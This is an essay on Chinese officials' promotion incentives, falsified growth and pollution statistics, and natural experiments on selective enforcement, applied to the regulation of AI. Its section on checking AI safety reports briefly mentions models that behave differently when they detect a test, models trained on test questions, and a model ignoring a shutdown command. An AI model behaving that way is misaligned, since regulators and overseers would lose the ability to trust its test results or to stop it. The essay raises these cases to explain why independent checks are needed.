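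Researchers also have to decide what counts as a promotion. A governor who becomes vice-chair of the national legislature rises in rank but may lose power. Su and Tao counted such moves in their main test and left them out of a second one. Yao and Zhang counted any move from mayor to city Party secretary as a promotion. By their definition, 55.8 per cent of terms in city office ended in promotion, so promotion was common.

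Personal ties are just as hard to define. Landry, Lü and Duan found that 55 per cent of provincial Party secretaries had work ties to the Standing Committee, while Su and Tao, using a different definition, found 37 per cent. Su and Tao attribute much of the gap to the fact that Landry, Lü and Duan count officials appointed during a leader's term as that leader's clients.

The Party does not assign posts at random. Between 1978 and 2020, 68 per cent of Shanghai's top leaders won promotion, compared with 11 per cent in Ningxia, a small region in the north-west. Leaders already marked for promotion may get the best provinces, and a patron in Beijing can send money to a client's province. In either case, growth and promotion would be correlated even if growth did not cause any promotions. Yao and Zhang suspect that this affected Li and Zhou's result, since most members of the Standing Committee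 had worked in a few advanced regions that benefited from favourable policies.

Provincial data could also lead to the opposite error, missing a tournament that exists in counties. Governors have already won several promotions, and if growth decided those, the remaining candidates may be too similar for growth to separate them again.

### The Xi Jinping period

Xi became Party leader in 2012. Under the Party's 2019 rules on assessing officials, evaluators should not rely solely on regional GDP rankings or growth rates, or solely on colleagues' votes or opinion polls.

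Studies that examine each top leader's period separately disagree about how much growth ever helped officials win promotion. Sheng (2022) found that growth helped provincial leaders only under Jiang. Choi, Givens and MacDonald (2021), whose data run from 1989 to 2018, found that growth had no effect and that ties to the top leader helped only under Xi. Su and Tao found no reward for growth under any of the four leaders. Wiebe found no change in how city leaders won promotion after the anti-corruption campaign began in 2012. Loyalty clearly matters under Xi, whose former colleagues and allies filled the Politburo in 2022, but it may have mattered nearly as much before.

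Local scoring lists show more clearly what replaced GDP. In 2017 Laiwu District, in Shandong province, scored its township leaders out of 1,000 points. The list that Su and Tao reproduce has no item for GDP growth or local debt. Attracting businesses and investment was worth 100 points, construction projects 100 and government revenue 80. Party-building, discipline, public order and related work were worth 230 in total, recruiting talent 40, and technological innovation 10. Workplace safety was a veto target. Under this list, a township could earn points for an AI company's investment, taxes and staff without reporting any growth figure.

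Attracting investment has remained important elsewhere too. After its 2021 assessments, the Party committee of Gansu, one of the poorer provinces, planned to assess separately how well leaders in 14 cities attracted investment. Su and Tao's data end in 2020, before most of the AI rules. None of these studies estimates how much security, debt or technology now counts towards actual promotions.

### Do officials work harder when promotion is possible?

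Officials may pursue growth because they believe it will get them promoted, even if it won't. So a better test for the AI question is whether leaders who still have a chance of promotion behave differently from those who don't.

Xi, Yao and Zhang (2015), in *Competence versus Incentive in Political Selection*, used retirement rules to test how promotion incentives affected growth in Chinese cities between 1994 and 2011. City leaders retire at 60 and normally need to serve at least three years in a new post, so those over 57 rarely move up. Growth rose as leaders approached 57, and the effect disappeared once they passed it. Many promotions take place when a Party congress is held, and growth rose more strongly as one approached. But differences in ability between leaders explained more of the variation in growth than these incentives did.

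*Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (2023), by contrast, finds no significant effect of competition for promotion on officials' effort, using data on city budgets and loans to local government financing companies from 2000 to 2015. Local governments can inflate growth figures, so the surge before age 57 could include false reporting as well as extra work. But borrowing and spending capture only part of what a leader can do to help companies.

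### Other reasons to favour companies

Local leaders can want growth without expecting promotion. Su, Tao, Xi and Li argued in 2012 that local leaders wanted tax revenue, because a 1994 reform had shifted revenue to the central government and local governments needed a growing economy to make up the shortfall. Wiebe (2021), in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, mentions this as a possible explanation without endorsing it. A 1994 reform cannot explain the growth of the 1980s, but it fits local governments' later interest in companies that pay tax. Companies also bring jobs, and the Party's 2009 assessment guidelines include urban employment and residents' incomes.

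City governments sell land-use rights, so a new industrial or technology park can earn them money directly and raise the price of nearby plots. Leaders can also use land sales to do favours. In 2019 Chen and Kung reported that firms linked to the families of Politburo members bought land at large discounts, and that provincial Party secretaries who granted these discounts were more likely to win promotion.

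In *Are Princelings Truly Busted?*, Manso (2026) found that nearly a third of the 1.2 million land sales in Chen and Kung's data exactly duplicated other entries. Without the duplicates, connected firms still paid about 55 per cent less than other buyers paid for land within 500 metres. The discount shrank after 2012. But Manso could not check whether giving discounts helped officials win promotion, because the published data do not show which official was responsible for each sale.

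Patronage can also weaken the link between ability and promotion. Su and Tao argue that a competent subordinate is valuable to rivals and therefore more dangerous to a ruler. In their data, 44 per cent of leaders with a work tie to the dominant leader had a university-level education, compared with 57 per cent of those without such a tie. The difference is in the direction they expected, though education is a crude measure of ability.

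Officials also fear blame. In the Party's annual assessments, colleagues and subordinates vote on a leader's performance. If fewer than two-thirds rate the leader "excellent" or "competent", superiors issue a warning. If more than a third rate the leader "incompetent", the leader may face demotion or dismissal. Su and Tao see the system mainly as a way to punish poor performance. The threat may be mild, since Gansu's 2021 assessments rated almost 99 per cent of 2,038 leading officials excellent or competent. Missing a veto target or being involved in a public scandal is probably a greater danger to a career than a middling annual score.

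### If the tournament is weak

The evidence that growth wins promotion is less clear for provincial and city leaders, whose offices apply the AI rules, than for county leaders. County and district governments still matter because they recruit companies and can lobby the offices above them.

A weak tournament would not necessarily make enforcement stricter. Take the earlier illustration of an official who divides effort between growth and safety, and add a reward r for growth that comes from tax revenue instead of promotion. Safety effort becomes

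s = [a + bwθ − k(b + r)] / (1 − k²)

Suppose the total reward for growth stays at 1, but promotion supplies only a fifth of it and tax revenue the rest, so that b is 0.2 and r is 0.8. Safety effort then falls from 1.2 to 0.35 in the high-reward case, and from 0.67 to 0.24 in the low-reward case. This happens because superiors can make promotion depend partly on safety, while a company's tax payment is worth the same to the city however well the city has inspected the company.

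If revenue is the main motive, adding AI safety to the criteria for evaluating officials would achieve less than the tournament theory suggests. Beijing would have to change how tax revenue is shared, or take enforcement away from the governments that depend on that revenue. Large taxpayers would get the most lenient treatment, including in cities whose leaders are too old for promotion. If patronage matters more, leniency would depend on a company's political connections instead of its size.

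Fear of blame could make officials stricter about failures that the public would notice, such as a companion app harming a child. It would do little to make them stricter about an ethics committee that never meets, unless an accident exposed the problem.

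## Forensic tests for falsified growth and pollution figures

Most studies of promotion rely on growth figures that local governments report themselves. If officials can falsify these figures, a city may rank near the top only because its leader exaggerates. Few officials admit to doing this, so researchers look for signs of falsification in the figures.

Researchers use three main methods to detect falsified figures. The first compares a reported figure with something that should move with it but is harder to fake, such as electricity use or the brightness of cities at night. The second looks for bunching, a suspiciously large number of results that only just meet a target. The third checks whether reported figures change when automated reporting begins. If reported pollution jumps that day while the air stays the same, the earlier figures were too low.

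### Growth figures that do not add up

Local statistics bureaus formally belong to the National Bureau of Statistics, but local governments fund them and promote their staff. The national bureau knows this makes local figures unreliable. It calculates national GDP from surveys, censuses and administrative records instead of adding up provincial totals.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, compared the provinces' GDP figures with the national bureau's. From the mid-2000s the provinces together reported about 5 per cent more GDP than the bureau did. By sector, all of the excess was in industry. By type of spending, it was in investment, where the gap reached about 13 per cent of GDP in 2016, while consumption figures matched. Provinces may have double-counted some companies that operate in several places, so the gap alone does not prove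 that anyone lied. In the mid-1990s the provinces reported 4 to 6 per cent less than the bureau, although by most accounts they were already competing on growth.

Chen and colleagues then used value-added tax to check whether the national bureau had corrected the local figures enough. Tax authorities use a computer network to compare what sellers and buyers declare, so revenue from the tax should rise roughly in line with industrial output. But revenue fell from 12.9 per cent of reported industrial output in 2007 to 9.3 per cent in 2016. A 2009 reform that let companies deduct equipment purchases explains some of the fall, but even after that year revenue grew 3.4 percentage points a year more slowly than reported output. Chen and colleagues estimate that China's growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 1.8 percentage points below the official rate.

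Ni and Jiang (2024), in *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, cite Holz, who found no compelling evidence that the national growth figures were falsified, and Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, who calculated that growth between 2003 and 2012 was faster than reported. The evidence that local governments exaggerate growth is stronger. Between 1999 and 2016, average reported growth was 9.33 per cent in the national figures, 11.06 per cent in the provincial ones and 11.73 per cent in the city ones. Growth targets are also higher at each lower level of government.

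Satellites provide a measure that no local official controls. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with night-time light in democracies and autocracies. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the sample at 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. In simplified form, suppose that a 1 per cent increase in light goes with β per cent of true growth everywhere, and that autocracies multiply their true growth by 1 + s before reporting it. Then:

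reported growth in democracies = β × growth in light

reported growth in autocracies = β(1 + s) × growth in light

Dividing the second slope by the first gives 1 + s. Martinez estimates s at about 0.35, so an autocracy that grows by 2 per cent reports 2.7 per cent. The estimate depends on light and growth having the same true relationship in both groups, and the result held when Martinez accounted for differences in economic structure and development. The study compares whole countries, so it cannot show whether Chinese mayors exaggerate to win promotion.

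Some Chinese governments have admitted falsifying figures. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, said that cities and counties there had inflated fiscal revenue by at least 20 per cent between 2011 and 2014. When the province stopped, reported revenue fell from 319 billion yuan to 213 billion in one year. In 2018 the government of Inner Mongolia admitted padding its 2016 industrial output by 40 per cent. Ni and Jiang report that the national bureau uncovered 89 cases of statistical fraud in 2019, for which 1,289 officials and business people were punished.

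These cases show how large the falsification could be, but not why officials did it. Officials could also have reasons to report too little. Ni and Jiang found less exaggeration in rich coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Fujian, and even under-reporting in some places. They suggest that governments with healthy budgets may want to look poorer to hand less revenue to Beijing.

### Do officials falsify growth to win promotion?

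To link false figures to promotion, researchers need to show that exaggeration increases when promotion is at stake. Wallace used electricity data to show this. According to a 2007 American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became premier, judged Liaoning's economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, and regarded GDP as "for reference only".

Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, subtracted electricity growth from reported GDP growth in 30 provinces each year from 2000 to 2009. The difference has two parts:

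GDP growth − electricity growth = (true growth − electricity growth) + invented growth

The difference was about 1 percentage point larger in years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor. The margin of error was about 1 point either way, so the true effect could be close to zero. Quarterly figures gave increases of 1.2 to 1.5 points. An extra 1.5 points could lift a province from average to near the top of the rankings.

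This points to falsification only if the first part of the difference did not also rise in those years. Leaders might really have expanded services, which use little electricity, before a change of post. Wallace therefore controlled for industrial growth and the size of the service sector, and the effect remained, as it did when construction was included.

Even so, officials may have motives other than promotion for inflating growth in turnover years. A departing governor may want a better post, but a new one may want to look competent immediately, and outsiders cannot tell which of them was in charge when the figure was produced. Wallace also suggests that statisticians might inflate growth as a courtesy to a departing leader, or that provincial officials might do so to discourage Beijing from sending a reformer.

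Ni and Jiang used the age limit on promotion, which gives a more direct test. They estimated true growth in 277 cities between 2003 and 2013 from four other growth rates:

true growth ≈ 0.48 × bank loans + 0.15 × electricity + 0.14 × freight + 0.27 × night light

They treated the difference between reported growth and this estimate as falsification. As a check, they looked at 41 cities accused in news reports of inflating growth. Reported growth there exceeded the estimate by an average of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points in provinces with no reported cases. They chose weights that made average city growth match the national rate, so the method would miss any exaggeration in the national rate.

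Falsification was relatively high among city Party secretaries aged 47 to 57 and dropped sharply from age 58, when their chance of promotion ends. It was lowest in a secretary's first year in a city and highest around the fourth, a year before the formal term ends. Both patterns fit promotion incentives, but Ni and Jiang found no similar age pattern among mayors.

Younger secretaries falsified less than those in their fifties. This is harder to explain, because younger secretaries would hold a higher post for longer and so have the most to gain from promotion. Ni and Jiang argue that younger secretaries are better at producing real growth and so have less need to invent it. They also found that the same secretary falsifies less with age. But that test does not adjust for the calendar year, which rises with a secretary's age, so falsification could have been declining among secretaries of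 all ages.

Another of their results follows partly from defining falsification as reported growth minus estimated true growth. When estimated true growth was 1 point lower, estimated falsification was about 0.95 points higher, which means only that reported growth hardly changed with the estimate. This could happen because officials inflated their figures to cover every shortfall or because true growth was poorly estimated.

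Growth targets also seem to affect falsification. Among cities with the same estimated growth, a target 1 point higher was associated with about 0.45 points more falsification. But a city might set a higher target because it expects real growth that the four indicators miss. Ni and Jiang cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that cities met or narrowly beat their growth targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them, and provinces about four times as often. Real effort near the end of the year could account for some of this.

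Ni and Jiang also describe a study in which Zhou and Zeng used the age limit to compare mayors who were still eligible for promotion with those who were not. Reported GDP was 2 to 3 per cent higher under the eligible mayors, but growth in night-time light was only 0.5 per cent higher. Some of the surge in growth that Xi, Yao and Zhang found before age 57 may therefore have come from inflated figures.

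Connections appear to reduce exaggeration. In Ni and Jiang's data, city secretaries who owed their first city leadership post to the current provincial leader falsified about 0.7 points less. *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) similarly found less over-reporting in cities where higher-level leaders had strong informal networks. A provincial leader with trusted contacts in a city may learn the truth without relying on the city's reports, or a well-connected secretary may have less need to impress.

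None of these studies shows that false growth figures won anyone a promotion. Wallace points out that officials may inflate GDP even if it is only a secondary criterion, because they want every advantage. So provincial and city leaders may falsify growth figures even though growth is only weakly linked to their promotion; they need only believe the figures might help.

### Too many clean days

Chinese cities also had reason to under-report pollution. In the 2000s the environment ministry scored cities partly on "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. Air quality made up 20 points of a city's environmental grade. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula used from 2006 to 2010, where p is the share of clean days in the year:

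score = 20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

A city scored nothing if fewer than 30 per cent of its days were clean and full marks if more than 85 per cent were. In between, each extra clean day was worth about a tenth of a point. Lowering a day's pollution index from 101 to 99 added a clean day, but lowering it from 180 to 110 did not, so officials had the strongest reason to adjust readings just above the cut-off.

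Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. They looked for a sudden drop in the number of days at the cut-off, measured by

θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

If days just above the cut-off are half as common as days just below it, θ is about −0.69. If the readings haven't been falsified, θ should be close to zero. A city can get more clean days by closing factories or restricting traffic, which lowers readings. But the weather also affects pollution, so a city can't control it precisely enough to create a sharp break at one value.

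For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide), 61 cities had a suspicious break, while chance alone would produce about six. The 61 included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing, but not Shanghai. Ghanem and Zhang found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as clean. Suspicious reporting was also more common on days with good visibility and little wind, when residents were less likely to notice that the air was dirty.

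Cities could lower their reported pollution without making up numbers. A daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of readings, so an official could blame faulty equipment and discard the dirtiest hours. The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a break.

The break at the cut-off links false reporting to the way superiors scored cities, but not to promotion in particular, because Ghanem and Zhang did not compare mayors with different career prospects. A city might cheat to avoid criticism or win an environmental award.

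### When machines took over the reporting

Automated monitors made it possible to measure how much pollution cities had been hiding. Beijing ordered a first group of cities to switch to them by January 2013 and a second by January 2014. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, but the readings now went to the central government in real time. Software could compare neighbouring stations and raise an alert if one station's readings looked wrong.

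*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation, while a satellite measure of haze did not change. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among cities that switched on the deadline and so could not have picked a convenient season.

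Reported PM10 was still about a quarter to a third higher over the year after automation, in a comparison with cities that had not yet switched. Daily averages also had to include more hours of data after the switch, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this stricter rule could not explain the increase. The new data showed no bunching at the air quality thresholds.

Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 cities the estimated increase was above 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air had under-reported more. Ghanem and Zhang had found clearer signs of manipulation in richer cities, but their statistic measures how confident one can be that a city cheated rather than how much.

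Greenstone and colleagues do not closely link the cheating to promotion. They found that the characteristics of cities explained more of the variation in cheating than those of Party secretaries and mayors. Dirty cities may have hidden more pollution because their leaders feared punishment for it, and leaders with no prospect of promotion could fear this too.

Automation stopped much of the false reporting, but cities found other ways to improve their readings. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that used satellite data to compare air near the monitors with air elsewhere. The researchers found 121 documents from 72 cities that set out measures near monitors, such as limits on coal use and traffic. After automation, signs of industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor became 10.1 per cent less likely relative to unmonitored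 areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which is consistent with cities spraying water to suppress dust. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had previously manipulated their data. Although the readings were more accurate after automation, they were less representative of the whole city.

This behaviour can occur without a Chinese promotion tournament. Under the American Clean Air Act, some monitors operate only once every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air in areas with these monitors was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped make the air cleaner on those days. American local governments face penalties if their air fails federal standards, and fear of those penalties may be enough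 to cause this behaviour.

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* describes an auction of contracts to maintain China's pollution monitoring stations. Six companies with national businesses each won two contracts covering cities spread around the country. A company that works in many provinces depends less on any one mayor, but its staff still have to visit the stations and could come under local pressure.

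Automated reporting has been less effective for GDP. In 2012 the national statistics bureau began requiring larger companies to enter their figures directly into its own database, bypassing local officials. That year Henglan, in Guangdong province, reported industrial output of 8.51 billion yuan, but the bureau checked and found only 2.22 billion. Unlike air monitors, which measure pollution directly, the GDP system still relied on figures that companies entered, and local officials could influence those companies.

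### Checking AI safety reports

AI filings are more like Henglan's output figures than like an air monitor's readings, because companies write them and the provincial and central reviewers may both miss the same lie. The table lists outside checks that regulators or researchers could try.

| Report | Possible independent measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of filed services | Services found in app stores and on websites | Services that few people use |
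| Claims about a chatbot's answers | The same questions put to the live service | Special treatment of testers |
| Claims about training data | None outside the company | Almost everything |
| Test pass rates | Repeat tests by another laboratory | Models prepared for the test |
| Incidents that harm users | Complaints, court cases and press reports | Harm that users do not notice |
| Incidents inside a company | None, unless other systems are affected | Most failures during development |
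| Ethics reviews | None outside the company | Committees that approve everything |

Public chatbots are probably the easiest to check. A regulator can open an ordinary account, ask the questions used in the security assessment and compare the answers with the company's results. The tests would have to be unannounced, or a company could give inspectors a more cautious version of the model, much as American cities had cleaner air on monitoring days. Some models reportedly behave differently when they detect a test, so even an honest company could submit accurate results that don't reflect how its model normally behaves.

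Bunching of scores just above the pass mark would be weak evidence of false test results. Bunching helped detect false pollution figures because cities could not control air quality precisely. But a developer can adjust a model and retest it until it barely passes, so bunching could result from real improvements, selective reporting or training on the test questions. Researchers would learn more by giving the model new questions of equal difficulty and seeing whether its score fell.

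Incident counts have the same weakness as penalty counts, since a province that makes complaints easy will record more incidents even if its companies are safer. Complaints sent directly to the CAC's national reporting platform are a better check than a province's own count, if local officials cannot delete or discourage them. The company may have the only record of a failure inside its laboratory, such as a model ignoring a shutdown command.

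An independent measure can also stop being independent once officials have a reason to manipulate it. Wallace notes that Chinese energy statistics understated coal use around 2000, when the government was closing small mines. Electricity figures were useful for checking GDP partly because superiors paid less attention to them. If Beijing ranked cities by the number of AI complaints, the complaint figures could become as unreliable as growth figures.

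The central CAC could approximate the independent check that satellites provide by testing a random sample of services from each province and comparing the results with the provincial office's records. If it finds many unlabelled or unfiled services in a province that reported none, either local enforcement is weak or the province's reports are false.

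## Natural experiments on selective pollution enforcement

The strongest causal evidence on how local officials apply central rules that slow growth comes from natural experiments, in which a policy or an accident of geography puts officials under different pressure in places that are otherwise alike. Economists have found several in China, using its rivers and air monitors. These experiments help show how strictly officials apply a rule to companies, while falsified figures show only what officials tell their superiors. They are also more reliable than comparisons of strict and lax cities, which differ in wealth, industry and much else.

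### Factories on either side of a monitoring station

A water monitoring station can detect pollution only from upstream, so a factory just downstream doesn't affect a city's reading. Officials who cared only about the river would treat it the same as an identical factory just upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream and just downstream of 161 stations, using data from 2000 to 2007.

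The environment ministry set up its network of river monitoring stations in the 1990s, mainly for scientific purposes, and chose sites based on the river's depth, speed and width. Factories just upstream and just downstream of a station should therefore have been similar, and before 2003 they did have similar productivity, profit, employment and capital. In 2003 the ministry set water quality targets for the stations, and local leaders' promotion began to depend partly on the readings.

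In simplified form, the model is

productivity = a × downstream + b × distance + c × (downstream × distance) + station + industry + chance

where "downstream" is 1 for a factory below the station and 0 for one above it. The terms with b and c allow productivity to change gradually along the river, so a captures only a sudden jump at the station itself. The station and industry terms remove average differences between places and between industries.

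Upstream factories in polluting industries were about 30 per cent less productive than downstream ones, or about 24 per cent less when comparing only factories in the same industry around the same station. Productivity reflects enforcement here because treatment equipment adds to a factory's costs without adding to its output. Upstream factories had about one more wastewater treatment facility each and ran for about 170 to 290 fewer hours a year. They also discharged 52 to 57 per cent less chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution in water.

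The rest of the results are hard to explain in other ways. There was no gap in industries that don't pollute, or in polluting industries before 2003. The gap also vanished when He and colleagues treated the stations as if they stood 5 kilometres from their real sites. Sulphur dioxide emissions, which a water station doesn't measure, were the same on both sides.

The estimates imply that downstream factories paid about 60 per cent less in discharge fees than upstream factories while discharging about twice as much COD. Upstream factories would then have paid at least five times as much per unit of COD. This figure is rough because the fees and the emissions come from different sets of firms and the fees also cover other waste.

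He and colleagues then split the polluting factories into groups. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Polluting factories | Upstream productivity compared with downstream |
|---|---|
| City Party secretary young enough for promotion | 43% lower |
| City Party secretary too old | 12% lower, not statistically significant |
| Private | 36% lower |
| State-owned | No clear gap |
| 50 or more employees | 39% lower |
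| Fewer than 50 employees | 6% lower, not statistically significant |

The first two rows link selective enforcement to promotion by comparing leaders younger and older than about 56. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. But He and colleagues got a similar result when they followed the same secretaries past the age limit for promotion, so lasting differences between younger and older leaders can't explain it.

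Large factories near the stations got the strictest treatment. This does not fit well with the view that local governments mainly want tax revenue, which would give them reason to treat large factories most leniently. Large factories may have polluted more, so that acting against them was the fastest way for officials to improve a reading. State-owned factories seem to have escaped the stricter treatment, though the sample has only 513 of them.

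Officials reduced pollution as well as moving it around. Between 2002 and 2007 the average water-quality reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale, and national industrial COD emissions fell. Guojun He and colleagues estimate the cost at more than 800 billion yuan in lost industrial output. Local leaders who wanted promotion were willing to impose heavy costs on companies when their superiors could see the benefit.

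### Pollution at provincial borders

Provincial borders provide a similar test, because pollution released in the last county before a border mostly harms the province downstream. Cai, Chen and Gong (2016), in *Polluting thy neighbor*, studied what happened after Beijing told provinces in 2001 to cut water pollution by about 10 per cent in five years. By their account, officials measured progress towards this target by estimating each factory's discharge from its production, using a formula for its industry, rather than by using readings from monitoring stations.

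Cai and colleagues worked with groups of four counties. County A is the last one on a river before it leaves a province, and county B is the first one across the border. Counties a and b are their neighbours, also on the border but away from the river. In each county, the gap is the output of water-polluting industries minus the output of other industries, both in logarithms. The effect of being the last county on the river is

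(gap in A − gap in B) − (gap in a − gap in b)

Using gaps instead of total output removes the effect of anything that helps every industry in a county, such as a good road. Subtracting the neighbours' gaps removes the effect of anything that makes one province better suited to polluting industries, such as cheap raw materials. The remaining difference is an advantage that only polluting industries on the river have.

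Across 58 such groups on 24 rivers, polluting industries produced about 20 per cent more in the last county than they otherwise would have. The same comparison in the middle of provinces showed no effect. Water-polluting firms in the last county also paid about 11 per cent less in pollution fees than similar firms in interior counties, which suggests that officials there were more lenient.

It is less clear that the 2001 target caused this. When Cai and colleagues compared the years before and after 2001, the increase was statistically significant for the number of new firms, but not for output or the total number of firms. Provinces may already have been exporting some of their pollution before 2001. National COD emissions fell by only 2 per cent in five years, far short of the target.

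Beijing then toughened the penalties for missing the target. The plan for 2006 to 2010 set binding targets for COD and sulphur dioxide, and at the end of 2007 the State Council ordered the removal of officials whose areas missed them. Upstream provinces became responsible for the water they sent downstream, and downstream provinces could report them. In *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013) tested whether this changed behaviour, using readings from 499 stations, 127 of them at provincial borders. They subtracted the change at interior stations from the change at border stations, which removes national trends, such as better treatment technology, if those trends affect both kinds of station equally.

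*Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, reports that COD at border stations was 12.6 milligrams per litre before the change, about 70 per cent above the interior level. After the change, COD fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere. New mills in the paper industry, which discharges the most COD of any industry, also opened farther from border stations than before, but not farther from interior ones.

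Part of the extra fall at border stations may be due to their higher starting levels, since an equal percentage cut everywhere would produce a bigger absolute drop there. Combined, the figures from the two versions give a fall in COD of roughly 55 per cent at the borders and 39 per cent in the interior between 2004 and 2010. On those figures, the higher starting point would account for about half of the extra fall, and the rest still suggests more effort at the borders.

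Lead, mercury, phenol and petroleum were not in the evaluation criteria, and they did not fall any faster at the borders, although they are more dangerous to health than COD. Dissolved oxygen, which was also outside the criteria, rose at border stations. Kahn and colleagues read this as a deterioration, but more dissolved oxygen normally means cleaner water, and a rise is expected when COD falls. So efforts to reduce COD may also have reduced some pollution that officials weren't scored on, where the same treatment reduces both.

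COD at provincial borders also fell faster where the leaders on both sides were 60 or younger. In the 2013 version of the paper, this held for provincial Party secretaries but not for governors. This is some evidence of career motives among provincial leaders, for whom the link between growth and promotion is weakest. An official may respond more reliably to a clear threat of removal than to an uncertain reward for growth.

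The two border studies are only partly consistent. Provinces apparently tolerated more polluting industry at their downstream edges when Beijing relied on estimated provincial totals, and cleaned up those edges when it relied on readings taken there. But Cai and colleagues found that the concentration of polluting industry generally increased up to 2008, when border water was already improving. Both findings can be true if factories treated more of their wastewater while producing more. The readings began to matter in 2003 according to He and colleagues, but only under the later plan according to Kahn and colleagues.

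The border problem can also appear under disclosure rules. Woodhouse's *Undisclosed Pollution* examines 180 counties along 20 rivers after rules required disclosure of environmental information. Polluting firms and their emissions increased in downstream counties, while water pollution fell in the others.

### When pollution entered officials' evaluations

In late 2005 Beijing made cutting sulphur dioxide the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, asked whether this could make officials enforce an environmental rule at the expense of growth. Like Kahn and colleagues, they compared changes over time, which cancels out national trends and lasting differences between cities. They found that the new evaluations significantly reduced emissions.

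Emissions fell unevenly within cities. *Rural-Urban Inequality in Pollution Control in China* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that for every 1 per cent cut required of a city, emissions in its rural counties fell by 0.71 per cent less than in its urban ones. Illness was also 0.35 per cent more common in rural counties for each 1 per cent of required cuts. Yet output and employment there did not rise, so if city leaders were neglecting the countryside to protect growth, they did not succeed.

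Officials also adjust their effort during the year. Zhou Li'an, who named the promotion tournament, co-wrote *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which uses daily air quality data from Chinese cities to study an incentive that combines a minimum standard for air quality with a strong reward for growth. Once a city is certain to meet its air target, its leaders gain little from further effort on pollution. The city's industry and geography do not change overnight, so a sudden change in air quality at that point probably comes from a change in enforcement.

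Air quality deteriorated significantly once cities were sure to meet their target. It tended to improve once they could no longer meet it, which is harder to explain if officials care only about passing. They may want to miss the target narrowly to limit the blame. This improvement was weaker in cities under more pressure to grow their economies. A minimum standard for AI safety could have the same flaw, with officials working to meet it and then returning to recruiting companies.

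### New air monitors

River studies mostly infer enforcement from productivity or pollution. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng (2024) observed it directly in local governments' records of penalties. In 2015 the central government installed 552 air monitors in 177 cities that previously had none. For the 2020 version of the paper, they classified more than 55,000 enforcement records by firm, violation and punishment.

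The study compared firms near a new monitor with firms farther away in the same city, before and after installation. Both groups answered to the same mayor and environmental bureau, so a new mayor or a bigger budget would not explain a difference between them. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the monitors arrived. Firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor became 60 per cent more likely to face enforcement, while enforcement of water and solid waste rules did not change.

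Axbard and Deng also compared whole cities, to check whether inspectors had merely moved from one side of the city to the other. Central government rules set the number of monitors by a city's population and area, so a city just above a cut-off received more monitors than an almost identical city just below it. The typical city had three monitors, and each extra one raised enforcement across the city by about 20 per cent and lowered pollution, as measured by satellite, by about 3 per cent.

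Enforcement also became better targeted. Heavy polluters received harsher punishments, and cities punished more when low rainfall made the air worse, which they had not done without monitors. Monitoring appeared to work only where the mayor was still young enough to be promoted. Axbard and Deng found little sign that residents paid more attention to pollution after the monitors arrived, so pressure from higher levels of government is the more likely cause.

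In this case, competition for promotion strengthened enforcement. The mayors with the most to gain from promotion responded most to the monitors, because their superiors scored them partly on air quality. This matches the theoretical case in which superiors reward safety heavily and can see enough of it.

The effect was larger after the central government handed control of the monitors to outside companies. But *Strategic Capture of Monitors* reports that local governments began buying more from the company assigned to monitor them. After these purchases, both reported pollution and enforcement against polluters near the stations fell.

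### Enforcement that swings or overshoots

Officials can also enforce unevenly over time. In *The Political Regulation Wave* (2022), the political scientist Shiran Shen argues that air pollution control in Chinese cities rises and falls with local leaders' terms in office, because leaders tighten or relax it according to what their superiors reward at the time. An inspection in one year of a leader's term may therefore be a poor guide to enforcement in the next year.

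Uneven enforcement can also mean punishing companies that have done nothing wrong. Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) describes what it calls blunt force regulation, in which authorities suspend or close factories across an area whether or not each one has broken the rules. Van der Kamp argues that this helps higher officials control lower ones, because it is easier to see whether a factory is shut than to tell whether an inspector has been thorough. Local documents found by He and colleagues also threatened polluters with suspension or temporary closure.

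Closures like these reduce pollution quickly, but they give factories little reason to invest in compliance, since clean factories may close along with dirty ones. The AI equivalent would be a city that ignores companion apps for years and then suspends all of them after one scandal. That city would look strict if enforcement were measured by the number of penalties.

### Did provinces race to the bottom?

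Unlike selective enforcement, a race to the bottom requires one province to copy another. China Water Risk's *No Safe Haven For Polluters* describes such a race among some Chinese provinces and cites research finding that polluting plants move mainly between provinces rather than abroad.

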